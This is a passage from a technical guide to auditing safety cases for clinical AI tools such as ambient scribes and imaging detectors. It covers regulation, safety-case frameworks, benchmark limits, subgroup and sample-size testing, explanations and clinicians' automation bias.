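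*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the studies tested a model on data from institutions or populations not used to develop it, and only one analysed risks to patients. A leaf claim such as "the error rate is below 2%" means little until its author defines what counts as an error, the unit in which errors are counted and the product version tested.

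### What the NHS asks of hospitals

Like other digital tools, an ambient scribe needs a safety case under both DCB0129 and DCB0160. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also tells organisations to have users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. Hospitals should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and check that the product works for people with different accents. A pilot may last up to four months, but the supplier must still meet these requirements during it.

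NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. An entry is therefore evidence that a supplier sent in documents, and an auditor still has to read them.

A scribe's legal status depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. According to MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a tool that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. A tool that suggests diagnoses is a device, and so is one that orders tests without a clinician's confirmation. A tool that only summarises also becomes a device if its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", and a general disclaimer does not change that.

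Version 3 of NHS England's guidance conflicts with MHRA's position by describing summarisation by generative AI as a function that would probably make a product a medical device. An auditor should follow MHRA on device status, since MHRA enforces device law, but should expect to find hospitals that relied on NHS England's description in good faith.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that summarising involves judgement, because the software decides what is important enough to include. The College also fears that clinicians and trusts will bear more of the responsibility for errors. The first point is sound, since a doctor who relies on a summary relies on that selection. The practical loss of oversight is smaller than it may seem, because the registry previously required only the lowest class of device registration, for which most manufacturers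 declare their own compliance. But device manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale, and that duty does not cover a scribe outside device law.

The intended purpose is also hard to enforce. NHS England warns that users who can type free-text instructions might unintentionally make a scribe go beyond its intended purpose. MHRA does not treat misuse or stray output as creating a new purpose, but it expects manufacturers to prevent foreseeable misuse by design before relying on warnings. An auditor can read the sales material and then prompt the product for a diagnosis. If it gives one, the hazard log should include that behaviour, whatever the product's legal status.

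HSSIB, the national safety investigator for health services in England, may provide better evidence on actual harm. *The use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* announces an HSSIB investigation into how scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to patient harm, with a report due in summer 2027.

### The BIG argument

Whoever writes a safety case for an LLM product has to decide where claims about the rented model belong. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure with four modules. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (joining technical claims to social ones) and grounded (building on established safety engineering). The last column of the table below applies each module to a scribe.

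| Module | What it argues | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected | Whether patients with some accents get worse notes, and who accepted that |
| System safety | The whole system is safe enough, inside and outside its normal operating conditions | What staff do when recording fails or a clinic runs late |
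| Purpose-specific model | A model for a particular task meets requirements that come from the hazards | Limits on missed allergies, and tests with the real prompt and templates |
| General-purpose model | The underlying model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Which capabilities the supplier tested, and which controls cover the rest |

The purpose-specific module uses the AMLAS stages. It can also include the safety argument for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. For example, if a scribe takes a medication list from the patient's record, the manufacturer would use this module to argue that the software finds the current list.

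Above all, Habli and colleagues want auditors to be able to trace each harm to a requirement, a measurement and the data behind it. Their example is a sepsis model whose developers, as in the AI Clinician study, added a training penalty for a hazardous behavior, sudden changes in the dose of a blood pressure drug. They also changed the model's inputs, and sudden dose changes fell from 35% of cases to 8%. A scribe manufacturer usually cannot retrain its rented language model this way, so an auditor who traces a missed allergy may find that the safeguard is a prompt, a template or an automatic check on the finished note. The auditor should ask for evidence that the safeguard reduces the error.

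The general-purpose module is the least suited to clinical work. Habli and colleagues adapted it from arguments about catastrophic misuse, such as help with making biological weapons. A developer using those arguments can show either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Any LLM can invent a finding, so a scribe's safety case has to show that controls reduce the risk.

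Habli and colleagues call for more case studies but do not work through a clinical LLM themselves. The ethics module has had an early trial on Dora, a system that telephones patients for routine follow-up. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) held four workshops, described in *Ethics in conversation*, and identified a risk they had not expected, that Dora might restrict the autonomy of frontline clinicians. A search limited to injuries to patients could easily have missed this risk. Three of the six authors worked for Dora's developer, and the results were interim, so the trial is better evidence that the module's questions are useful than that Dora is acceptable.

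### The CSIRO templates

Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, focus on the kinds of claim, argument and evidence that an AI safety case can contain. They divide claims into assertion-based, constrained and capability-based. For a scribe, these might be, respectively, that its notes are accurate, that they are safe to use if a clinician approves them, and that the model cannot place orders. Arguments can be demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative, and evidence ranges from tests and expert opinion to formal proofs and data from daily use. The categories can overlap. Lee and colleagues also provide templates for connecting claims, arguments and evidence, and four longer patterns for problems such as model updates and the lack of an agreed right answer.

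Once the type of argument is named, an auditor knows what evidence to expect. "This scribe's notes are no worse than our doctors' notes" is a comparative claim, so the auditor also needs the doctors' error rate, measured in the same way. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same encounters. That evidence would count against the claim. The physicians' 20% also suggests that the reviewers defined hallucination broadly, which an auditor would miss by looking at the 31% alone.

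Under CSIRO's proposal, government bodies or accredited third parties would also audit safety cases, using a "validator" to check that each case is complete and consistent, that its evidence is authentic and that its controls still work. A registry would store the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. These checks would catch a missing test report or an outdated control but would be less likely to catch a hazard that nobody had thought of. The framework's worked example concerns government tenders, so its value in medicine is still untested. A hospital could use BIG to decide where a claim belongs and the CSIRO categories to decide what would support it.

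### Accuracy scores and dangerous errors

Manufacturers often support claims about an LLM with its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a higher score means safer answers. The researchers used a framework called SaFE-Scale to test 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and the researchers called these high-risk errors. They used "dangerous overconfidence" to mean a clinically risky wrong answer that a model gave consistently when the question was repeated.

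| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Supporting evidence written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

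The last two rows show the problem with relying on accuracy, because the more accurate search method also produced more high-risk errors and more dangerous overconfidence. The difference in high-risk errors is small, between one and two questions in 200, and on another safety measure, fewer of the more accurate method's answers contradicted the clinician's evidence. In the sixth condition, the researchers filled the prompt with as many retrieved passages as the model could take. Accuracy barely changed, at 74.0%, but the average response time rose from 18 to 27 seconds.

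Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on how people deploy a model than on which model they choose. Deployment condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and model family for 8%. This probably exaggerates the difference, because in two of the six conditions the models received evidence from a clinician who knew the correct answer. Those two conditions also produced by far the best accuracy and the fewest high-risk errors, so accuracy and safety sometimes improved together. The results support the narrower conclusion that a gain in accuracy does not establish a gain in safety, so developers have to measure both.

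The averages also hide the fact that dangerous errors were concentrated in certain questions. On each of the 15 riskiest questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer when given only the question. Replacing one model with another would often have left the error in place, and letting three models vote did not solve the problem. The models' answers were almost as stable when they were dangerously wrong as when they were right, so a warning based only on the model's uncertainty would be a weak risk control.

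Multiple-choice questions are very different from consultations, so these percentages do not predict how often a scribe will make mistakes. But they do limit the claims a benchmark score can support. A score of 95% on a medical examination may be a reason to try a model, but it does not support a leaf claim about missed allergies, because the examination did not include the scribe's transcripts, prompt or templates. For that claim, the auditor needs results from the product as installed, with harmful errors counted separately.

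### What the hospital has to take on trust

An AI scribe usually involves at least three organisations: the hospital, the scribe's manufacturer and the company that supplies the LLM. Each can check different claims. Access is easiest at the hospital, harder at the manufacturer and hardest at the LLM supplier.

| Claim | Who holds the best evidence | What the hospital's auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
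| Notes are accurate enough in this clinic | The hospital | Compare a sample of notes with the recordings |
| No note enters the record without approval | The hospital and the manufacturer | Try to save an unapproved note |
| The product does not offer diagnoses | The manufacturer | Try many prompts, which can disprove the claim but not prove it |
| The product uses a stated model version and prompt | The manufacturer | Inspect configuration records, if the contract allows it |
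| The supplier trained the model on suitable data and tested it for known dangers | The model supplier | Read the supplier's documents and any outside evaluation |

Outside evaluations of general-purpose models exist, but they may not cover the hazards in a clinic. Habli and colleagues describe an early joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by British and American government institutes. The institutes examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to develop software and the strength of its safeguards. A scribe manufacturer could cite such a report under the general-purpose module, but it would contain no evidence about whether the scribe leaves information out of notes.

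Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, propose that developers of health LLMs explain which values they want a model to follow, how they trained it to follow them and how they monitor it for harm in use, and give evidence that it behaves accordingly. The proposal is mainly about mental health support, where harm can build up over months of conversation. It would give an auditor a clearer account to question, but Williams and colleagues admit that there are few reliable ways to detect failures in training before a model reaches users. A good description of the training is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in a clinic.

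The hospital's safety case should state any claims the hospital cannot check as assumptions and cite the supplier's document for each. The auditor can then ask what would happen if one of them were false. A mistake in the supplier's account of its training data may do little damage to the argument if the hospital has tested the notes itself, but it could undermine the top goal if the supplier's test report is the only evidence that the notes are accurate.

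The assumption most likely to fail unnoticed is that the model version has not changed. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any of the three scribes, so they could only date their notes, some to June 2026 and most to August. A hospital in the same position could not tell whether the product it tested in June was the one its doctors were using in August. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with MHRA to NHS leaders, asks boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. But the hospital's contract is normally with the scribe manufacturer and does not bind the model supplier. So the auditor should also ask whether the manufacturer's contract with the model supplier entitles it to notice of a new model, and how long the manufacturer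 can keep using the old one while it repeats its tests.

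## Examining and testing the evidence

An auditor needs documents, data or the tool itself to check a leaf claim, such as the prostate team's claim that its measures control missed cancers. The supplier may refuse to hand over some of these, so how firm a conclusion the auditor can reach depends largely on what they can access.

### What to ask for, and what to accept instead

The first five rows of the table are ordered by how readily suppliers share the evidence, from most to least. Logs come last because they exist only once a hospital is using the tool.

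| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead | What to ask for if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the supplier claims, for which patients and which version | A careful file can describe a poor product | Written answers to a fixed list of questions, signed by a named person |
| Data descriptions | Which patients, hospitals and scanners the data cover | Totals hide the records that developers threw out | Counts by hospital, scanner, age and sex, with a reason for every exclusion |
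| Test results | How the tool performed on one set of cases | The supplier chose the cases and the alarm threshold | Numbers of hits, misses and false alarms in each patient group |
| Outputs on the auditor's own cases | How the tool performs on local patients | A small sample can miss a serious fault, and the auditor's labels may be wrong | A supervised test on the hospital's own installation |
| The model itself | How the output responds to controlled changes in the input | Its internal numbers rarely explain a decision | A test interface that accepts altered images |
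| Logs from use | What the tool and the staff did with real patients | A missed case may leave no trace | The hospital's own reports, incident records and repeat scans |

A supplier who won't share the whole technical file may still provide a model card, a short standard summary of what a model does and how it performed. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of medical centres, technology companies and federal agencies, publishes templates for these cards. In *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, 2026), seven evaluators scored the coalition's guide and tools 5 out of 5 for public accessibility but only 2 for operational maturity. An auditor therefore can't count on finding a completed card, even though blank templates are easy to find.

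*The medical algorithmic audit* treats access to the full training data as a low priority. A deep learning model can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still do badly on new ones, so its training errors don't reliably predict how it will perform in daily use. A datasheet, which describes where the data came from and who labelled them, is more useful and takes the supplier little work to provide. The auditor should also get a diagram of how each image travels from the scanner to the model, including any point where software discards images, because discarded images never appear in the accuracy figures.

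In black-box testing, auditors run new cases through a tool and record the answers. White-box testing also gives them the model's code and internal settings. The paper argues that black-box access provides most of the benefit, and that developers should offer it through a web portal or programming interface. This is right for counting errors, but a supplier's portal may run a different version from the hospital's, so testing the hospital's own installation is safer where possible.

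Auditors should set the pass mark before they see results. In *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024) borrow the design of an equivalence trial, which tests whether two treatments differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. They compare a language model with human experts in a single-blind design and calculate beforehand how many records they need. They have used the method on a model in a large public health network. A tool could pass such a test and still add risk, because AI tools and human readers tend to make different mistakes even when they make the same number.

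Logs show what happens to real patients, but hospitals rarely record the right answer for every case. An auditor may have to rely on user complaints and adverse event reports, which contain only the errors somebody noticed. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) describes what to log as a gap in earlier research on auditing. A hospital should therefore specify in its contract what will be logged, including at least the model version, the time, the case, the output and what the clinician did next.

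### The medical algorithmic audit, stage by stage

*The medical algorithmic audit* adapts a five-stage method that Raji and colleagues designed for internal audits of AI in general. Its running example is Lauren Oakden-Rayner's audit of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditor establishes what the tool is for and what benefit it should bring. The hip model was meant to detect fractures at the top of the thigh bone, so that patients reached an orthopaedic ward and surgery sooner. The auditor also lists any outcomes so severe that they should never happen. A safety case already contains much of this in its context and top goal, so the auditor's remaining task is to compare them with how the hospital actually uses the tool.

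In the second stage, mapping, the auditor traces the patient's path through the hospital and uses failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method, to work out how each step could fail. Each failure gets a risk priority number, which combines scores for severity, frequency and how hard the failure is to detect. The hip audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, with frequency ranging from at most once in six months (1) to several times a day (4). It left out detection because staff would struggle to notice most of the failures, so nearly all would have had the same detection score.

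The paper warns against treating the risk priority number as a measure of safety. If an auditor multiplies the severity and frequency scores, a catastrophic failure that happens once in six months and a trivial one that happens several times a day both get 4. The number is useful only for deciding what to test first.

Next, the auditor collects the documents, data and earlier test results. Oakden-Rayner had unusually good access, which included the model, its design documents, the test images and heat maps of the areas that influenced each output.

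Testing is the next stage, and the paper calls it the hardest to standardise because every tool has its own risks. It suggests starting with exploratory error analysis, in which the auditor looks at each known mistake, alongside some correct cases, to see what the mistakes have in common. Many of the hip model's errors involved abnormal bones, such as those deformed by Paget's disease. These errors alone couldn't give an error rate for abnormal hips, because they left out the ones the model got right. The auditors therefore labelled every abnormal hip in the data and found that the model was wrong on 50% of them, compared with 2.5% of all cases.

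Subgroup testing compares performance between kinds of patient or image. Some groups are easy to form because the records already contain age, sex or hospital. The paper reproduces results from ten data sets for a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease. The tool detected at least 91.8% of the eyes that needed referral in each data set, but its false alarm rate ranged from about 8% to 27%. A hospital that saw only the detection rates could badly underestimate the extra work caused by false alarms.

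Other clinically important groups are not labelled in the data. One model for finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an overall area under the curve of 0.87. The data didn't record which patients already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, so someone had to mark them. The area under the curve was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it performed best on patients whose doctors already knew about the collapse. An auditor of the X-ray tool at Hospital H should ask for results on patients without drains before almost anything else.

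Subgroup results need confirmation because an auditor who tests enough groups will find one with poor results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The paper recommends using subgroup tests to find groups that may be at high risk, then checking those groups in a large enough sample.

DeGrave and colleagues used adversarial testing to mislead a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using the letters that mark the left and right sides of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. An auditor with a test interface can change one feature at a time to see which causes an error. An auditor without access to the model can still collect real images with features that might mislead it, but will find it harder to tell which feature was responsible.

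In the last stage, reflection, the auditor compares the results with the intended use and recommends what to do. The developer might retrain the model or move its alarm threshold. The hospital might add human checks, stop using the tool for certain patients or withdraw it. For the hip model, the paper suggests monitoring false alarms in deformed bones and, if this confirms the problem, excluding those patients. Excluding them works only if someone can identify them before the tool runs, and it may leave them with worse care. The paper also recommends agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which the hospital immediately stops using the tool.

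### A test procedure tried on three tools

Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, describe audits with technical, clinical and regulatory parts, which an independent body, perhaps one appointed by a government, could carry out. Their approach grew out of a joint project of the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *ML4H Auditing*, had already tried the technical part on tools for diabetic eye disease, Alzheimer's disease and leukaemia. The procedure has four steps:

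1. The developers hand over the model and test data.
2. They fill in a questionnaire about the intended use, the data, the legal and ethical issues and the known limits.
3. Test engineers look for differences between patient groups, disturb the inputs to see whether the outputs hold up, and examine explanations of individual outputs.
4. The engineers put the results in a standard report.

The questionnaire took developers between half an hour and two hours. It was worth the time because it showed that the eye tool's makers wanted to detect the disease early, but their model only separated healthy eyes from diseased ones. The makers of the Alzheimer's tool did not mention in their answers that they had excluded 1,472 of 2,254 records. The excluded people had mild cognitive impairment or another status that was neither healthy nor Alzheimer's, so the data lost many of the patients a doctor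 would find hardest to classify. A signed questionnaire is a reasonable fallback, but an auditor should compare it with the record counts.

To look for bias, the engineers divided each group's error rate by the rate in the largest group. They counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. The table gives the results for the share of Alzheimer's cases the tool missed. The data came from two research collections, ADNI and EDSD.

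| Group | People tested | Cases missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 129 | 15% | 1.00 |
| EDSD | 67 | 31% | 2.05 |
| Aged 50–59 | 7 | 50% | 2.33 |
| Aged 60–69 | 39 | 15% | 0.70 |
| Aged 70–79 | 108 | 21% | 1.00 |
| Aged 80 or over | 42 | 20% | 0.93 |
| Women | 99 | 18% | 1.00 |
| Men | 97 | 24% | 1.36 |

The rule can't distinguish a real problem from the effect of a small sample. The worst ratio comes from seven people, and the published 95% interval for their miss rate runs from 13% to 87%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation appears to use everyone in the group, while only people with Alzheimer's can be missed. The rule also labels the 60–69 group unfair, although the tool missed fewer cases there than in the reference group. The difference between the two collections deserves more attention because it is large and based on more people.

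The developers had not set aside any data for testing, so the engineers retrained the model on 586 people and tested it on the other 196. Strictly speaking, the results apply to this retrained model, not the developers' original.

The disturbance tests had a different weakness, because the engineers used standard computer effects that did not always match clinical conditions. The eye tool performed worst on simulated frost and fog, which do not occur in an eye clinic. Oala and colleagues admit that some effects were unsuitable, and that nobody can yet simulate certain real faults, such as the changes in an ageing blood sample. An auditor should ask the staff who take the images what commonly goes wrong and test for that. For the leukaemia tool, some disturbances made the model more confident in its wrong answers, which is worth checking for in any tool that shows a confidence score.

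The engineers couldn't test the leukaemia tool for bias because the images came with no information about the patients. *Machine Learning for Health* describes such missing information as a common obstacle and recommends routinely recording details such as the type of scanner. If a supplier can't say which scanners produced its test images, the auditor should report any claim that the tool works on "all major scanners" as unsupported. None of the three audits included a clinical study, so they could not establish that any of the tools helped patients.

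### How many cases are enough

A hypothetical tool flags possible bleeding on head CT scans, and its supplier reports that it missed none of 299 bleeds. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. A tool that misses one bleed in 200 would detect all 299 about 22% of the time.

If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n bleeds is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate that would make this chance exactly 5%:

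Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 299 bleeds, the one-sided upper limit is 0.997%, which just supports a claim that the tool misses fewer than 1% of bleeds. With 298, the limit would have been too high to support that claim. The usual two-sided interval would reach about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of the one-sided limit.

Suppose that 40 of the 299 patients were taking blood thinners. The tool missed none of their bleeds either, but the upper limit for this group is 7.2%. The supplier can truthfully report no misses in any group, yet the evidence is compatible with the tool missing one in 14 bleeds in this one. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 documents, lists insufficient subgroup sizes among the usual faults of health data.

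A single miss among the full 299 bleeds would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To support the 1% claim with one miss, the supplier would need 473 bleeds. An auditor should ask whether the supplier chose the sample size before testing and whether it ran other tests that it did not report, because one good result out of four tests is much weaker evidence than a good result from one planned test.

Collecting the cases is slow. If 2% of head scans show a bleed, a hospital needs about 15,000 scans to find 299 bleeds. It would need roughly 112,000 scans to find 299 bleeds in patients on blood thinners, if the proportion of such patients is the same as in the supplier's test. Few hospitals can do that, so the supplier should pool results from several sites or make a more modest claim about this group.

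The auditor also has to work out what the error rates mean for a normal workload. Suppose that in daily use the tool has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of bleeds, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of scans without a bleed unflagged. Over 10,000 scans with a prevalence of 2%:

- Misses = scans × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10
- False alarms = scans × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) = 10,000 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 980

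| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No bleed | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,170 | 8,830 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 1,170 alarms, or 16%, are real. If the supplier had tested the same tool on a set in which half the scans showed a bleed, about 90% of the alarms would have been real. Both figures are correct, so a supplier who quotes the 90% figure should also state the prevalence. Overall accuracy is even less informative here, because a tool that never flagged anything would be right on 98% of scans, while this tool is right on 90.1%.

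False alarms are a safety problem because they may lead staff to ignore the tool. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool for detecting bleeding in the head. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought that the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. These are opinions rather than measured error rates. Still, a safety case that relies on staff responding to alarms should include evidence that they do.

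### Tests on familiar data

Developers often test a model on part of their own data, so the test cases come from the same hospitals, scanners and labelling team as the training cases. If the model has learned a misleading shortcut from the training cases, that shortcut may work equally well on the test cases.

*The medical algorithmic audit* gives an example from brain scans taken at several sites. Before the researchers standardised the images, the largest differences between the scans came from the site rather than the patients' brains. If one hospital supplied most of the patients with a disease, a model could score well by recognising that hospital's scanner. A test on more scans from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal this.

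A model's performance can vary a lot even across the sources of its training data. The retrained Alzheimer's model was trained on both research collections but still missed twice the share of cases in one as in the other. It might do even worse at a new hospital. Vigeant and colleagues cite analyses in which FDA-cleared AI devices performed much worse outside the settings where they were developed.

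An auditor can begin with how the developers divided the data. No patient should appear in both the training and test sets, and at least one test should use hospitals that contributed no training data. Recent cases are better for testing than old ones because of drift. A test on data similar to the training data is still useful if the tool does badly, since there is little reason to expect better results elsewhere.

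### Explanations of single outputs

Some suppliers offer explanations of a model's outputs as evidence that it relies on sensible factors. For an image, the explanation is often a heat map of the areas that influenced the output. For a table of patient data, a method called SHAP estimates how much each measurement raised or lowered the prediction.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations of how a model reaches its outputs to the documents that DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require. They would appear at five points: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and surveillance after release. The paper's example is a simulated sepsis warning system. SHAP explanations indicated that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual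 symptoms. The team would add this risk to the hazard log, retrain the model and put the new SHAP results in the safety case.

The first half of the example is a good use of explanations, because they drew attention to a hazard that somebody could then test. The second half is less convincing. After retraining, the model's use of the measurements looked more balanced, but the example does not include the counts of missed sepsis cases needed to show whether the model missed fewer patients.

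Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. That limit is sensible, but the paper also calls explanations core safety evidence, and an auditor should not accept them as such without the other tests. For language models, the paper suggests summaries of the model's step-by-step reasoning. These summaries are also generated text, and can sound reasonable without describing how the model reached its answer.

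Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, warn that methods such as SHAP may produce unstable or misleading explanations. They consider an explanation clinically meaningful if it is understandable, medically plausible, relevant to the decision and stable across similar patients. An explanation could meet all four conditions and still be wrong about how the model worked. Doctors can judge whether it makes medical sense, but they can't tell by reading it whether it describes the model correctly.

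Explanation methods gave mixed results in the trial audits by Oala and colleagues. The eye tool's heat maps were too noisy to interpret. For the Alzheimer's tool, explanations showed that being in one's fifties pushed the prediction towards disease, a useful warning about an age group with only seven people in the test. The leukaemia tool's heat maps highlighted the nucleus and body of the white blood cell, as a specialist would want, but the model had classified both of the published example images wrongly despite focusing on the right area.

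A simple experiment can show whether heat maps help staff catch errors. The auditor shows radiologists a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs, with and without the heat maps, and counts how many errors they find each time. If the numbers are the same, the hazard log should not list heat maps as a risk control.

### The claim that a clinician will catch errors

Many hazard logs rely on a clinician to review the output, often with training as the only support. Experiments give good reason to doubt that this is enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) highlights a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right,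 but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for moderately experienced readers were 81.3% and 24.8%, and even the very experienced ones managed 82.3% with right suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones.

The researchers invented the suggestions, and real products should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. It is hard to know which way this affects the result, because readers might trust a better tool even more and so be less ready for its rare mistakes. The study is good evidence that advice can mislead experts, but hospitals shouldn't use its percentages to calculate risk.

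Experience seems to help clinicians resist misleading AI outputs, though it is unclear by how much. In the breast imaging simulation in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading outputs nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while accuracy stayed about the same among trainees who had completed a breast imaging placement. A safety case based only on tests with consultants may therefore underestimate the risk on a night shift staffed by junior doctors.

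Training does not remove the problem either. In the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

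That trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be due to the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without advice.

Adding explanations to AI advice has produced mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The format of the explanation may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* had 101 American radiologists review 20 cases each. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them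 more likely to follow wrong advice, as *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports. An auditor should therefore ask for tests of the exact display that staff will use.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings instead, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, again with serious errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and traffic light based on three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings are promising, but they depend on the three models detecting the error. Wind and colleagues found radiology questions on which most of 34 models gave a dangerous answer, and the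 traffic light might stay green for questions like those.

There is also evidence that people sometimes check AI's work more closely than each other's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose. In the survey of radiologists who used the head-bleed tool, only 2 of 65 said they trusted it when it disagreed with their first impression. Radiologists who distrust the tool in this way are unlikely to follow a false alarm, but they may also dismiss a correct one.

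A safety case should be based on how often clinicians overlook the tool's errors. In the head CT example, the tool misses ten bleeds in 10,000 scans. If radiologists overlook 5% of those ten, an average of 0.5 bleeds go undetected. If the missing flag makes radiologists less careful, or if the tool misses the same faint bleeds that people find difficult, they might overlook 30%, or an average of three bleeds. Using the radiologists' ordinary 5% miss rate assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, and the auditor should ask for evidence of that.

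The auditor can measure how often radiologists overlook the tool's errors by mixing scans that the tool got wrong into a set of ordinary past cases and having radiologists read them all with the tool's output on screen. The readers should include junior staff and work at their normal speed. By the formula for zero misses, they would have to catch every error in a sample of 59 to support a claim that they overlook fewer than 5%. One hospital would need about 59,000 scans to collect that many errors, so the auditor will probably have to ask the supplier for errors from other sites.

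## Judging the argument and reporting findings

After testing the evidence, auditors must decide whether it supports the top claim, that the system is safe enough for this use in this setting. The size of many safety cases makes this difficult. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search a file that long for the argument may end up commenting mostly on its presentation. Working in a fixed order helps prevent this.

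### The order of work

The standard for Goal Structuring Notation recommends a review in four stages, each harder than the one before. Reviewers first make sure they can follow the argument. They then look for structural errors such as loops and unsupported claims, check that the wording is complete and clear enough to judge, and finally ask whether the premises justify the conclusion. An audit at a hospital also has to cover the local setting and end in a report, so the full sequence is longer:

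1. Check the scope and context against what the hospital does today. If the safety case for the X-ray tool covers version 2.1 and Hospital H now runs version 2.3, every claim under that context needs a fresh argument.
2. Trace every hazard in the log to a claim and every claim to evidence, then work back up from the evidence. Going down finds hazards and claims without support, and going up finds test reports that support nothing.
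3. Look for missing hazards in incident reports, interviews with staff and the logs of similar products.
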